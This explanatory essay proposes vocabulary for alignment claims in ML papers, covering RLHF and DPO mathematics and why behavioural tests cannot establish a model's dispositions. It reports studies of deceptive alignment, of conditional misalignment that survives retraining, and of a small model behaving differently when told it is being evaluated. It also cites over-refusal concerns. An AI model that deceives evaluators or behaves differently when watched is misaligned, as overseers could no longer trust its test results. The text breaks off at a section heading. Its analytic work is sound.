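# Proposed vocabulary and scoping norms for alignment claims in machine learning papers

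## What a paper claims when it calls a model aligned

In machine learning papers, "aligned" usually describes a language model that its developers have trained on people's preferences between answers. The word comes from older research on whether AI systems would pursue what people want. Readers bring that older meaning to papers whose experiments measure something narrower, such as how often a rater picks one answer over another. An alignment claim is any statement in a paper that a model is aligned, or more aligned than another model. Understanding such a claim takes some knowledge of how developers make and test these models.

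### Language models, preference training and benchmarks

A language model predicts the next fragment of a text and produces whole answers by repeating this step. Developers first train it on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web. At this stage it continues text well but answers questions rather badly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies the right name, then runs on into internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops.

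Much of that further training uses comparison pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the better one. For the data behind *Constitutional AI* (2022), a crowdworker picked the more helpful or more harmless answer, depending on the task. Another AI model can also do the labelling. A model trained on such pairs is preference-tuned.

The older way of using the pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, OpenAI's model for following instructions. A team of about 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. A reward model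 gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the fitting makes differences in score predict the human choice:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

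Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, does without the separate reward model. The trick is algebraic. For any reward there is a formula for the best model under the drift penalty, and one can run the formula backwards to find the reward that a given model implies. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets it out, that implied reward is

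$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In this expression $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Put the implied reward into the first equation and the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss that raises the probability of preferred answers against rejected ones, measured from the starting model. In RLHF and DPO alike, the comparisons convey just one thing about people: which answer somebody picked. (InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so even that is a noisy signal.)

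A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models by score. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems in which a program counts as correct if it passes the unit tests for its problem. Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none.

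Harm cannot be tested for directly. Ouyang and colleagues first asked labellers whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how somebody would use the text. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. These questions are an operationalisation of harm, which means a concrete measurement used in place of an abstract property.

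### Four claims in one sentence

The following abstract is an invention, in the usual form of a short paper on preference training.

> We train an 8-billion-parameter language model by direct preference optimisation on 60,000 comparison pairs. An AI judge prefers the trained model's answers to the starting model's in 68% of cases. On a test of harmful requests, refusals rise from 71% to 90%. We conclude that the trained model is aligned with human values.

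An AI judge is a second language model that reads two answers and picks the better one. The parameter count measures the model's size, and 8 billion is small by current standards.

"Aligned", in a sentence like the last one, can make any of four claims. From weakest to strongest:

1. The method claim: the developers trained the model by a certain procedure.
2. The behaviour claim: the model behaves well on certain tests.
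3. The intent claim: the model is trying to do what its operator wants, which is the sense the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the word.
4. The values claim: the model holds good values in general, whoever operates it.

The sample abstract establishes the method claim and partly supports the behaviour claim. It concludes with the values claim but gives no evidence about intent or values.

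Even a large amount of evidence that a model was trained well usually doesn't establish that it behaves well, and the same is true of inferring good intent from good behaviour.

Preference tuning is a method, and the behaviour it produces depends on what the labellers were choosing for. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained some models at Anthropic on helpfulness comparisons alone and others on helpfulness and harmlessness together. Both sets went through RLHF, but the helpfulness-only models were far easier to provoke into harmful answers. A single model's results also vary from test to test. On tasks where the answer should draw only on text in the prompt, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, but it showed no significant improvement on two tests of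 social bias.

The sample abstract reports tests, which give some evidence about behaviour. But the 68% is a relative figure, so it doesn't show whether either model's answers are good. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely about style, so a judge's preference may largely reflect style too. The model also fails to refuse one harmful request in ten. A model that refused everything, including harmless requests, would score 100% on the same test. Bai and colleagues warn of a mild form of this, in which too much stress on avoiding harm produces "safe" replies that don't address what the person needs. The score might also rise simply because a model is more capable. Presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety is called safetywashing, the subject of *Safetywashing* (2024).

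Inferring intent from behaviour is harder, because tests record a system's outputs, not what it is trying to do. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, point out that asking the system is not enough, since nobody knows whether to trust its answer. They also describe deceptive alignment, in which a system acts as if it pursued its training objective because doing so serves another objective. Ouyang and colleagues faced a similar problem in measuring honesty, which requires a model's statements to match its beliefs. They could not observe those beliefs, so they measured whether the statements were true.

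A model that does well on a test may still misbehave elsewhere. Training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common interventions can make such a model look repaired when it still misbehaves in response to certain cues in the prompt. The experiments include further training of misaligned models on helpful, honest and harmless examples, which is close to what many papers call alignment training.

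There is still a respectable argument for inferring alignment from behaviour. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) defines an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, and argues that an assistant which is always all three towards a group of people is likely to be highly aligned with that group's interests. That seems right, but the argument relies on definitions in which the assistant "will always try" to help, to inform accurately and to avoid harm. A finite test of outputs cannot establish that an assistant will always behave this way, or that it is trying to.

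Conversely, Kenton and colleagues note that an intent-aligned system need not behave perfectly, because it can try to do what a person wants and still make mistakes. A clumsy model with the right aims could score lower than a skilful model with the wrong ones on every benchmark in a paper. The four claims are therefore ranked by how much evidence each needs, and a stronger claim does not logically imply the weaker ones.

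The gap between intent and values is easier to see, because an operator can want something harmful. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced InstructGPT, acknowledges that models trained to follow instructions may become easier to misuse when told to produce unsafe output. The phrase "human values" also leaves open which humans are meant. Kenton and colleagues list an individual, a group, a company, a country and all of humanity as candidates. The InstructGPT labellers were a few dozen contractors working mostly in English, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of those labellers and of the researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". The sample abstract doesn't mention whose preferences went into its 60,000 pairs.

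### How the word came to describe existing models

The early papers that helped popularize the word "aligned" often used it more carefully than later papers do. In July 2021, Chen and colleagues found that Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of when its prompts contained subtle bugs. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped a little, and the gap between what the model wrote and what it could write grew with its size. They called this an alignment failure because the model was "not aligned with the user's intentions".

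Chen and colleagues count a model as misaligned if it outputs B where the user would prefer A, is capable of A, and can distinguish situations that call for A from those that call for B. These conditions are sufficient only, so a model that does not meet all three could be aligned or misaligned. They also wrote that it was unclear how far one can describe such models as having intent.

OpenAI's January 2022 post on InstructGPT used "aligned" as qualified praise, saying the company had made its models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned" but that they were still "far from fully aligned or fully safe". The InstructGPT paper, published that March, calls the definition of alignment a "vague and confusing topic". It aims for a model that acts in accordance with user intentions, adopts "helpful, honest and harmless" as its working definition, and measures alignment mainly by labellers' preference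 ratings. Within two paragraphs, the paper openly moves from a claim about following intentions to a test of behaviour. The labellers had not written most of the prompts, and the paper acknowledges that their interpretation of a prompt could differ from what its writer intended.

In April 2022, Bai and colleagues used "aligned models" as a category, in contrast to "raw" models without alignment training. One of their headings reads "Alignment with Human Values Has Many Benefits and Essentially No Cost to Performance". But they say they did not try to define "helpful" and "harmless" and mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words as they saw fit. The heading makes a claim about human values, while the data are crowdworkers' choices between pairs of answers. The sample abstract has the same gap between its claim and its data.

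Alignment researchers disagreed in an online exchange about who began this usage. One blamed OpenAI and the release of ChatGPT, and recalled complaining at the time that the usage would cause confusion. Another replied that Anthropic's assistant paper came out seven months before ChatGPT. Others brought up the Codex paper and the January 2022 post. Judging by the dates, the Codex paper is the earliest of these, but Chen and colleagues were reporting a model that fell short of being aligned, and the participant who mentioned their paper doubted that it was the first instance.

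*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), a widely used overview, takes helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as its criteria for alignment. It describes criteria based on behaviour, intent, incentives and inner objectives as "essentially similar" to these, or at least as calling for similar techniques. The claim about techniques is fair, since developers do apply RLHF in the hope of improving models on all of these criteria, but it does not help a reader tell which of them an experiment has measured.

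More recent textbooks and surveys use "alignment" to mean a stage of training. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces DPO as an "alternative alignment method", and *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) calls the phase in which developers apply RLHF the "Alignment Stage". In this usage, any model that has been through the stage is aligned, however it then behaves. Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Are Aligned Large Language Models Still Misaligned?*, tested models on safety, values and culture together, and reported alignment scores of only 63% to 66% for models specialised in one of the three. In their title, "aligned" refers to how developers trained the models and "misaligned" to how the models behave, so a model can be both.

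## Saying "preference-tuned": naming the training method

Authors can fix the sentence "the trained model is aligned with human values" by replacing "aligned with human values" with the name of the training method. A model trained with RLHF or DPO would be described as "preference-tuned". They then claim only that they used this kind of training, which their methods section will nearly always support.

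### Names that describe a hope

The argument for such labels is much older than language models. Drew McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) criticizes AI researchers for naming parts of a program after the abilities they hope to produce, such as calling a routine UNDERSTAND or a data structure GOAL. In a passage reprinted in Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), McDermott writes that anyone who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and misleads himself most of all. He advises renaming the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that it implements any part of understanding.

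McDermott found naming by purpose liberating in ordinary programming, where the task is well understood. A researcher attempting the first program that understands anything doesn't yet have a well-understood task. McDermott also suggested a compromise between a hopeful name and a blank one. If the researcher's theory is that understanding consists of finding intersections in networks of nodes, the loop can be called NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER, and readers can judge the theory for themselves. "Preference-tuned" is a name of this type.

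The alignment researcher Alex Turner quotes McDermott at length in *Dreams of AI alignment* and applies the argument to his own field's vocabulary, including "reward", "agent", "optimal" and "utility". In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number the training algorithm uses to adjust the model, but in ordinary English it is something one wants. Turner thinks researchers slip from the technical sense to the ordinary one when predicting what trained systems will pursue. He prefers "reinforcement", though he grants that it isn't perfectly neutral either. He estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours to word games of this sort.

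Although Turner's list omits "aligned", the word fits McDermott's pattern better than most of the entries do, because it names the outcome that training is supposed to produce. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, add that the word suggests two well-defined things being matched to each other. This obscures several choices, such as whether a system should match people's goals, interests or preferences, and whether it should match one person's or many people's.

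A commenter on Turner's post objected that critics should police arguments rather than language. When he says "expectation", he means a weighted average over a probability distribution, and he doesn't want to add a disclaimer each time. He argued that if a loaded word leads someone to a false conclusion, a critic can explain what the word means and point to the bad step. Turner replied that he had inferred confusion only after talking to people and finding errors in their reasoning that matched the words they used. Mitchell considers a similar defence, that such terms are harmless shorthand among experts, and answers that the public and the press don't know the terms are shorthand. Mitchell adds that the terms can also shape the experts' own thinking.

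The defence works better for "expectation" than for "aligned", because "expectation" has one textbook definition that an unsure reader can look up. An author can use "aligned" to make any of four claims, and someone reading the abstract cannot ask which one the author means.

Researchers have had the same quarrel over RLHF itself. In one online glossary, a contributor described RLHF as an alignment technique, and an editor removed the phrase. The editor objected that an uninformed reader would learn from it how people regard the method but not how it works. Others thought the phrase was obviously true, because developers use RLHF to push models away from bad responses and toward good ones. Both sides can be right, because "alignment technique" describes the method's purpose. RLHF can fail to achieve that purpose, so using it doesn't establish that the result is an "aligned model."

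The method label does have a drawback. Another commenter warned Turner that replacing a vague word with a technical phrase can make it seem that a hard question has gone away. People who ask whether a system is an agent are not asking whether its developers used reinforcement learning. Likewise, readers who want to know whether a model is aligned learn very little from hearing that it is preference-tuned, though with this label the author no longer appears to have answered their question.

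### What the training guarantees

The procedure behind the label has an exact description, and so does its best possible result. The rule that links reward scores to raters' choices is the work of the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, calls it the backbone of reward modelling. Its function $\sigma$ is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so the odds that a rater picks answer A over answer B come to

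$$\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = e^{r(x,A) - r(x,B)}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points wins 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding five points to every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. A reward model therefore has no score above which an answer counts as good.

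RLHF then looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

over the training prompts and over answers that $\pi$ itself writes. Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. As before, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, also called the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. The problem has an exact solution:

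$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal result of preference training is therefore the old model with each answer's probability reweighted in proportion to the exponential of its score.

DPO aims at the same solution by minimising the average, over the recorded comparisons, of

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

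Suppose that many raters compare the same two answers, A and B, and that a share $p$ of them picks A. The loss on this pair is lowest when the expression inside $-\log$ equals $p$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write answer A or answer B, and three in four raters pick A. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model favours A by three to one, like the raters. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, it favours A by $3^{10}$ (about 59,000) to one, so it will practically never write B, even though a quarter of the raters picked it.

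If the data contain only one judgment of the pair, then $p = 1$ and the right-hand side is infinite. If the model is flexible enough to fit each pair separately, the loss keeps falling as B's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. In that case, the reference model constrains the result only because training stops.

The guarantee is narrow. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the data are plentiful, and training minimizes the loss, then the model's odds between answers, relative to the starting model's odds, reflect the recorded comparisons.

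Even those conditions often fail. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one. No set of scores fits, because the three score differences must add up to zero. The formula's best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts even odds for every comparison. Lambert notes that preferences on complicated questions can be cyclic in this way. They also drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, and have many dimensions that the reward model has to reduce to one number.

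The comparisons are also relative. In *Preference Data*, Lambert points out that the "chosen" answer is often just the better of those shown, and that every answer to a prompt may be wrong. This matters when the answers come from models weaker than the one being trained. According to *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), about 80% of the winning answers in UltraFeedback, a popular comparison dataset, come from models that perform worse than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A developer who trains that model on UltraFeedback is mostly raising the probability of answers from weaker models. If winning answers typically rate 8 out of 10 and losing answers 6, a model that already writes answers rated 9 may have little to gain from imitating the winners.

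Training a model on human choices does not make it resemble humans. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, found that training on human preferences can make a model's answers less like those people write, even when both the preferences and the answers come entirely from humans. The effect grew as the preferences were weighted more strongly in either direction, and it also appeared under standard DPO. This is unsurprising, because if a model already writes exactly as people do, reweighting its answers by $e^{r/\beta}$ changes their distribution unless every answer has the same score. "Aligned with humans" could mean that a model gives the answers people like or the answers people would write, while "preference-tuned" at least indicates that the training targeted the answers people like.

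### Whose preferences, and about what

The share $p$ in the formulas depends on who the raters are and what they were asked, and the label identifies neither. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) offers the most useful tool for filling this gap. In Ernesto Laclau's political theory, an empty signifier is a term without a fixed meaning that different groups can rally around while each gives it a meaning of its own. Kirk and colleagues think "alignment" is such a term. People can agree on it in the abstract, but anyone who collects training data must decide which behaviours count and how to measure them.

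They break this into two decisions, which dimensions raters judge and who defines them. A dataset's dimensions are broad if raters judge something general, such as which answer is better, and specific if they judge a named trait, such as honesty. Its definitions are prescriptive if detailed guidelines give raters one fixed meaning, and descriptive if raters supply their own. Each of the four combinations has real examples.

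Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons of summaries by asking a broad question, which summary was best. But their definitions were prescriptive, because they told raters at length what makes a summary good, including its coherence, purpose and style. The dataset Nakano and colleagues collected for WebGPT, a question-answering model, is both specific and prescriptive. They chose one trait, helpfulness, and gave contractors a video and detailed instructions meant to make comparisons as unambiguous as possible.

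Zheng and colleagues had internet users compare pairs of chatbot answers through an interface that offered little more than "better", a tie, or both bad. The researchers did not explain what "better" meant, so the data is broad and descriptive. Ganguli and colleagues asked people to provoke a model into harmful output and then choose between its answers. This data is specific because it targets one trait, and descriptive because the researchers chose to let the testers decide what "harmful" meant. Bai and colleagues' helpful-and-harmless comparisons are also specific and descriptive.

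A developer could run DPO on comparisons from any of the four quadrants and truthfully call the result preference-tuned, but the training would mean something different in each case. In the three-to-one split, if the definitions are prescriptive, the dissenting quarter presumably misread the guidelines, and a method that all but erases their choice removes noise. If the definitions are descriptive, the dissenters may have understood the question and hold a different view, which the same method also all but erases. The loss function doesn't distinguish these cases, so a reader can learn which one applies only from the authors.

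Kirk and colleagues ask researchers to know and report their coordinates, but don't rank the quadrants. A broad question can reveal important behaviour that the researchers hadn't thought of, but it loses the reasons behind each choice. A specific question encodes what the developers care about, possibly at the expense of other things. Kirk and colleagues also grant that some traits need less explaining than others, citing a 1745 Polish dictionary whose definition of a horse is that everyone can see what one is. Harmlessness needs explaining in a way that length does not.

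The framework also raises the question of who the raters are. Kirk and colleagues observe that broad and descriptive data, which look like the most democratic kind, often come from a few crowdworkers in the United States, or from whichever internet users take an interest. The helpful-and-harmless data rely on raters' own interpretations but make no provision for recording who the raters were. *Editorial Alignment* (Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues, 2026) calls the result of this practice "aggregated intuition". Papers might also report when the data were collected. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that RLHF and DPO both fix the signal at that time, so a deployed model reflects annotators' past preferences even as its users and the world change.

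### Whether "preference" claims too much

If McDermott's test applies to "aligned", it should apply to "preference-tuned" too. "Preference" is an ordinary word for something in a person's mind, but the data record only which answer ranked higher.

Kirk and colleagues note that broad questions may encourage raters under time pressure to take shortcuts, such as choosing the longer answer. Lambert lists other biases that pass from data to model, including giving too much weight to an answer's opening words and favoring answers that flatter the reader. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that choice and preference are different. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset shows how loosely the two can be connected. It consists of Reddit upvotes, which its documentation equates with helpfulness, though nobody had asked the users to vote for helpful posts.

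*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) examines what a model may learn from such signals. It ran preference training on the small model Gemma-2-2B-it through an adapter that acts on interpretable features inside the model, so the researchers could see which features the training used. Training lowered the loss by favouring features of presentation over concepts like honesty, and it made the model's text less coherent. Removing the style features partly fixed the problem. The experiment covered only one small model and one dataset (UltraFeedback again), so the result may not carry over to larger systems, but it counts against reading "preference" as "considered judgement of quality".

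Often there is no human rater. Collecting human comparisons is expensive, with even a small contract costing around \$500,000, and Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. UltraFeedback's ratings came from an AI model. Whether a language model prefers the answer it picks is contested, and a paper on training methods does not need to take a side.

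Some comparison pairs involve no judge. For mathematics, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and mark the correct one as chosen. For instruction-following, Lambert describes prompting a model twice, once with a constraint such as starting each sentence with the letter g and once without it, and marking the answer written under the constraint as chosen. DPO works on these pairs, but they record a fact about the answers rather than anyone's preference.

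Current pipelines also include training without preference pairs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, for instance against a known solution or by running tests on code, and the result serves as the reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a separate method from RLHF, often with its own optimisation algorithm. According to Lambert, developers use preferences when there is no right answer. A model trained both ways is preference-tuned, but the label describes only part of its training, and perhaps not the part that most affects the behaviour in question.

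Defenders of the label can reply that "preference" is a technical term here, and that in the Bradley–Terry formula it means only that one item beat another. This shorthand defence is somewhat stronger than it was for "aligned". The technical sense is uniform across papers, and a reader who takes it too literally concludes that some people liked these answers, which is a much smaller mistake than thinking the model shares human values. "Comparison-tuned" would be more accurate, but it is unfamiliar and leaves out who did the comparing. It is more useful to add the source of the verdicts to the existing term, as in "preference-tuned on AI-labelled pairs", which is hard to misread.

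Authors can list the missing stages, which helps readers attribute a model's values to the right part of training. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the stances that models expressed on a range of topics during training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, set those stances. Preference training with DPO and two other algorithms, on UltraFeedback and the helpful-and-harmless data, then barely changed them. The finding is limited to these popular datasets, and comparisons chosen to contrast values might well have a larger effect. But a paper that attributes a model's values to DPO could be naming the wrong stage, and a label that mentions only DPO encourages readers to make the same mistake.

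A deeper objection applies even if the data record real preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons. On this view, preferences are evidence about values and can serve as proxies for them, but they are not what a system should ultimately be aligned with. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they come to want. These objections to preference as a goal of alignment do not count against "preference-tuned" as a name for the training method. If anything, they support the label by giving another reason not to treat "fits people's preferences" and "aligned with human values" as the same statement.

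### Who already uses the label

The proposal to replace "aligned" with "preference-tuned" has no clear author. McDermott and Turner give the reasoning for it but don't mention "preference-tuned", and Kirk and colleagues ask for "alignment" to be used more precisely, but not for its removal. The closest thing to a formal recommendation comes from *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026), which suggests using qualified alignment terms. One of these, "Preference Alignment", means that an AI system has preference-like states of its own and that these are desirable. *Agentic Large Language Models* uses the same term for matching a model to users' expectations. These conflicting meanings are a good reason to keep "tuned" in the label, since "tuned" can only refer to something developers did.

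Many researchers already use "preference tuning" or "preference fine-tuning" to name a stage in the training pipeline, because they need a term that covers RLHF, DPO and related methods but excludes supervised fine-tuning. Sebastian Raschka, in *What does it mean to align an LLM*, treats alignment as the broad effort to make a model helpful, truthful and safe, with preference tuning as one stage of it. Lambert talks about preferences because nobody can write down a formula for what people want from a model, so preference comparisons serve as a proxy.

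Most of this writing adopts the new term but still claims that the method aligns models. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) opens by stating that preference tuning "aligns" models to human judgments of quality, helpfulness or safety, then in the next sentence reports earlier findings that preference-tuned models become less helpful outside their training domain. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) defines preference fine-tuning as a technique for aligning models with preferences, goals or values. In commercial documentation, Seekr's *Preference tuning (DPO)* likewise promises "comparable alignment quality" to RLHF.

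A 2024 survey, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, is more cautious, putting "aligned" in quotation marks where it admits that researchers can't explain how preference tuning produces its effects. One study it cites used DPO to make GPT-2-medium, a small model, less toxic. The study suggested that training had bypassed the toxic capability without removing it, which would help explain why such models easily revert to their earlier behavior. While the mechanism remains this unclear, an author can vouch for which training procedure was used but not for how it changed the model.

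The sample abstract names its procedure but gives neither the source of its 60,000 verdicts nor the question behind them. Suppose that another language model made the choices, under instructions that asked for the more helpful answer and didn't define "helpful". The concluding sentence would then read:

> The trained model is preference-tuned. We used direct preference optimisation to fit it to 60,000 comparisons in which another language model picked the more helpful of two answers. The judging model's instructions did not define "helpful".

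## Saying "behaviourally aligned": limiting the claim to what was tested

"Preference-tuned" does not describe how a model behaves after training, which is what most readers want to know. Another proposal is to call a model "behaviourally aligned" if it meets a stated standard of behaviour on stated tests. An author who uses the term this way makes no claim about why the model behaves as it does or how it would behave outside those tests.

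### What the claim has to name

Calling a model "behaviourally aligned" means little unless the paper specifies the behaviour, the test set, the scorer, the model version and the test conditions.

The behaviour named in the claim has to be narrower than "safety", because a model can improve in one area of safety while getting worse in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the document reporting the developer's tests of the model, describes multi-turn conversations in which the model handled biological weapons better than before but surveillance and influence operations worse. On security tasks, it helped with benign and dual-use work more often than any other model compared, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Whether Opus 5.5 is "behaviourally aligned" depends on which of these results an author means.

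The author also has to set a pass mark, preferably before running the test. The sample abstract reports that refusals rose to 90%, but a reader can't tell whether 90% is good enough.

If the test set has 500 requests, a refusal rate of 90% has a sampling error of less than three points either way. That margin covers only requests like those in the set, so what the set contains usually matters more than its size. The scorer may be a person, a program or another language model. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) cites findings that AI judges have biases, including sensitivity to the order of the answers, and that they may score answers unreliably on tasks they cannot solve themselves.

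The model version and test conditions can change the result. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) complains that developers who report the same benchmark may use different versions, tools or settings. One important setting is the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic writes that updates to the system prompt on its chat site largely dealt with a group of problems, including some in child safety. The company still plans to address them in training. Someone who runs the same model without that prompt may therefore still see the problems.

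### From behaviour to disposition

Test results record behaviour, meaning what a model did on particular occasions. "Aligned" normally describes a disposition, a tendency that also covers occasions that haven't arisen, just as "soluble" describes salt even if nobody ever puts it in water.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) applies the distinction to language models, drawing on Aristotle's view of character as a stable organisation of dispositions. Zare argues that approved outputs alone are not enough to infer alignment, because different internal organisations can produce the same output. The inference would also need evidence that a model's dispositions remain stable under disturbance, unfamiliar inputs and changed incentives. Even a stable disposition to refuse harmful requests would not show what the model is trying to do, since intent is a separate property.

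Santos-Grueiro formalises the gap between behaviour and disposition. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all possible interaction histories, which are finite exchanges between a model and its user. An evaluation regime $E$, such as a benchmark, covers only a finite subset, $\mathcal{H}_E$. A hypothesis $\theta$ about what drives the model determines a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$, the probability of response $a$ given history $h$ and signal $z$, where $z$ is anything the model can observe that correlates with being tested, such as the format of a prompt.

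The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour only on $\mathcal{H}_E$.
2. The hypotheses under consideration include some in which behaviour depends on $z$.
3. Two different hypotheses, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, prescribe the same behaviour throughout $\mathcal{H}_E$ and different behaviour somewhere outside it.

It follows that $\theta$ and $\theta'$ produce every possible set of test data with the same probability, so no behavioural test using regime $E$ can show which is true. This is because the probability of a test transcript is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the model's responses, averaged over the signal. The inputs follow the test protocol under both hypotheses, and by assumption the responses have the same probabilities too.

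Suppose that the sample abstract's test consists of 500 blunt, one-line requests, and that the model refuses 450 of them. Under $\theta$, it refuses any harmful request with probability 0.9. Under $\theta'$, it refuses blunt requests with probability 0.9, but harmful requests that come up in the middle of a long conversation with probability 0.4. Both hypotheses give the observed result the probability

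$$\binom{500}{450}\, 0.9^{450}\, 0.1^{50}$$

A reader who thought $\theta$ three times as likely as $\theta'$ before the test should still think so afterwards. But if four in five harmful requests from real users come mid-conversation, the model will refuse 90% of all these requests under $\theta$ and $0.2 \times 90\% + 0.8 \times 40\% = 50\%$ under $\theta'$.

The test is still useful because it practically rules out a model that refuses 60% of harmful requests everywhere. Testing 100 mid-conversation requests would also separate the two hypotheses, since one predicts about 90 refusals and the other about 40. But another hypothesis could match $\theta$ on both tests and differ on requests in Portuguese, for example. Santos-Grueiro advises reading a passed test as placing the model in a class of hypotheses that would all have passed it. Wider tests shrink this class but don't reduce it to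 one member.

The members of such a class can differ in kind. In an example from the same paper, an agent has to cross a grid that contains lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails around the bridge, but half of the deployment layouts have none. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another navigates by the guardrails and fails when they are missing. A third minimises its steps and takes a risky shortcut whenever guardrails are scarce. All three cross safely in the tests, so the results cannot distinguish between the robust agent, the fragile one and the one with a different aim. Santos-Grueiro also showed that a real language model, the small Llama-3.2-3B, can comply fully when told that it is under evaluation and follow a different policy when told that it is in deployment.

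The second assumption does no work in the proof. Once two hypotheses agree on everything the test covers and differ elsewhere, the conclusion follows whether or not the model can detect a test. Detection matters for a different reason, which is how far behaviour in deployment can depart from behaviour in the test. The paper has a separate result about this. Let $R$ be the setting, test or deployment, each equally likely, and let $Z$ be everything the model can observe. Then

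$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z;R)}$$

Here $V$ is the largest difference between test and deployment in the probability of any kind of response. The mutual information $I(Z;R)$ measures how much the observation reveals about the setting, in natural-log units. If the only available cue identifies the setting correctly 60% of the time, the information is about 0.02 and refusal rates in the two settings can differ by at most about 20 percentage points. The limit rises to about 62 points for a cue that is right 80% of the time, and a perfect cue imposes no limit.

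### How well models recognise a test

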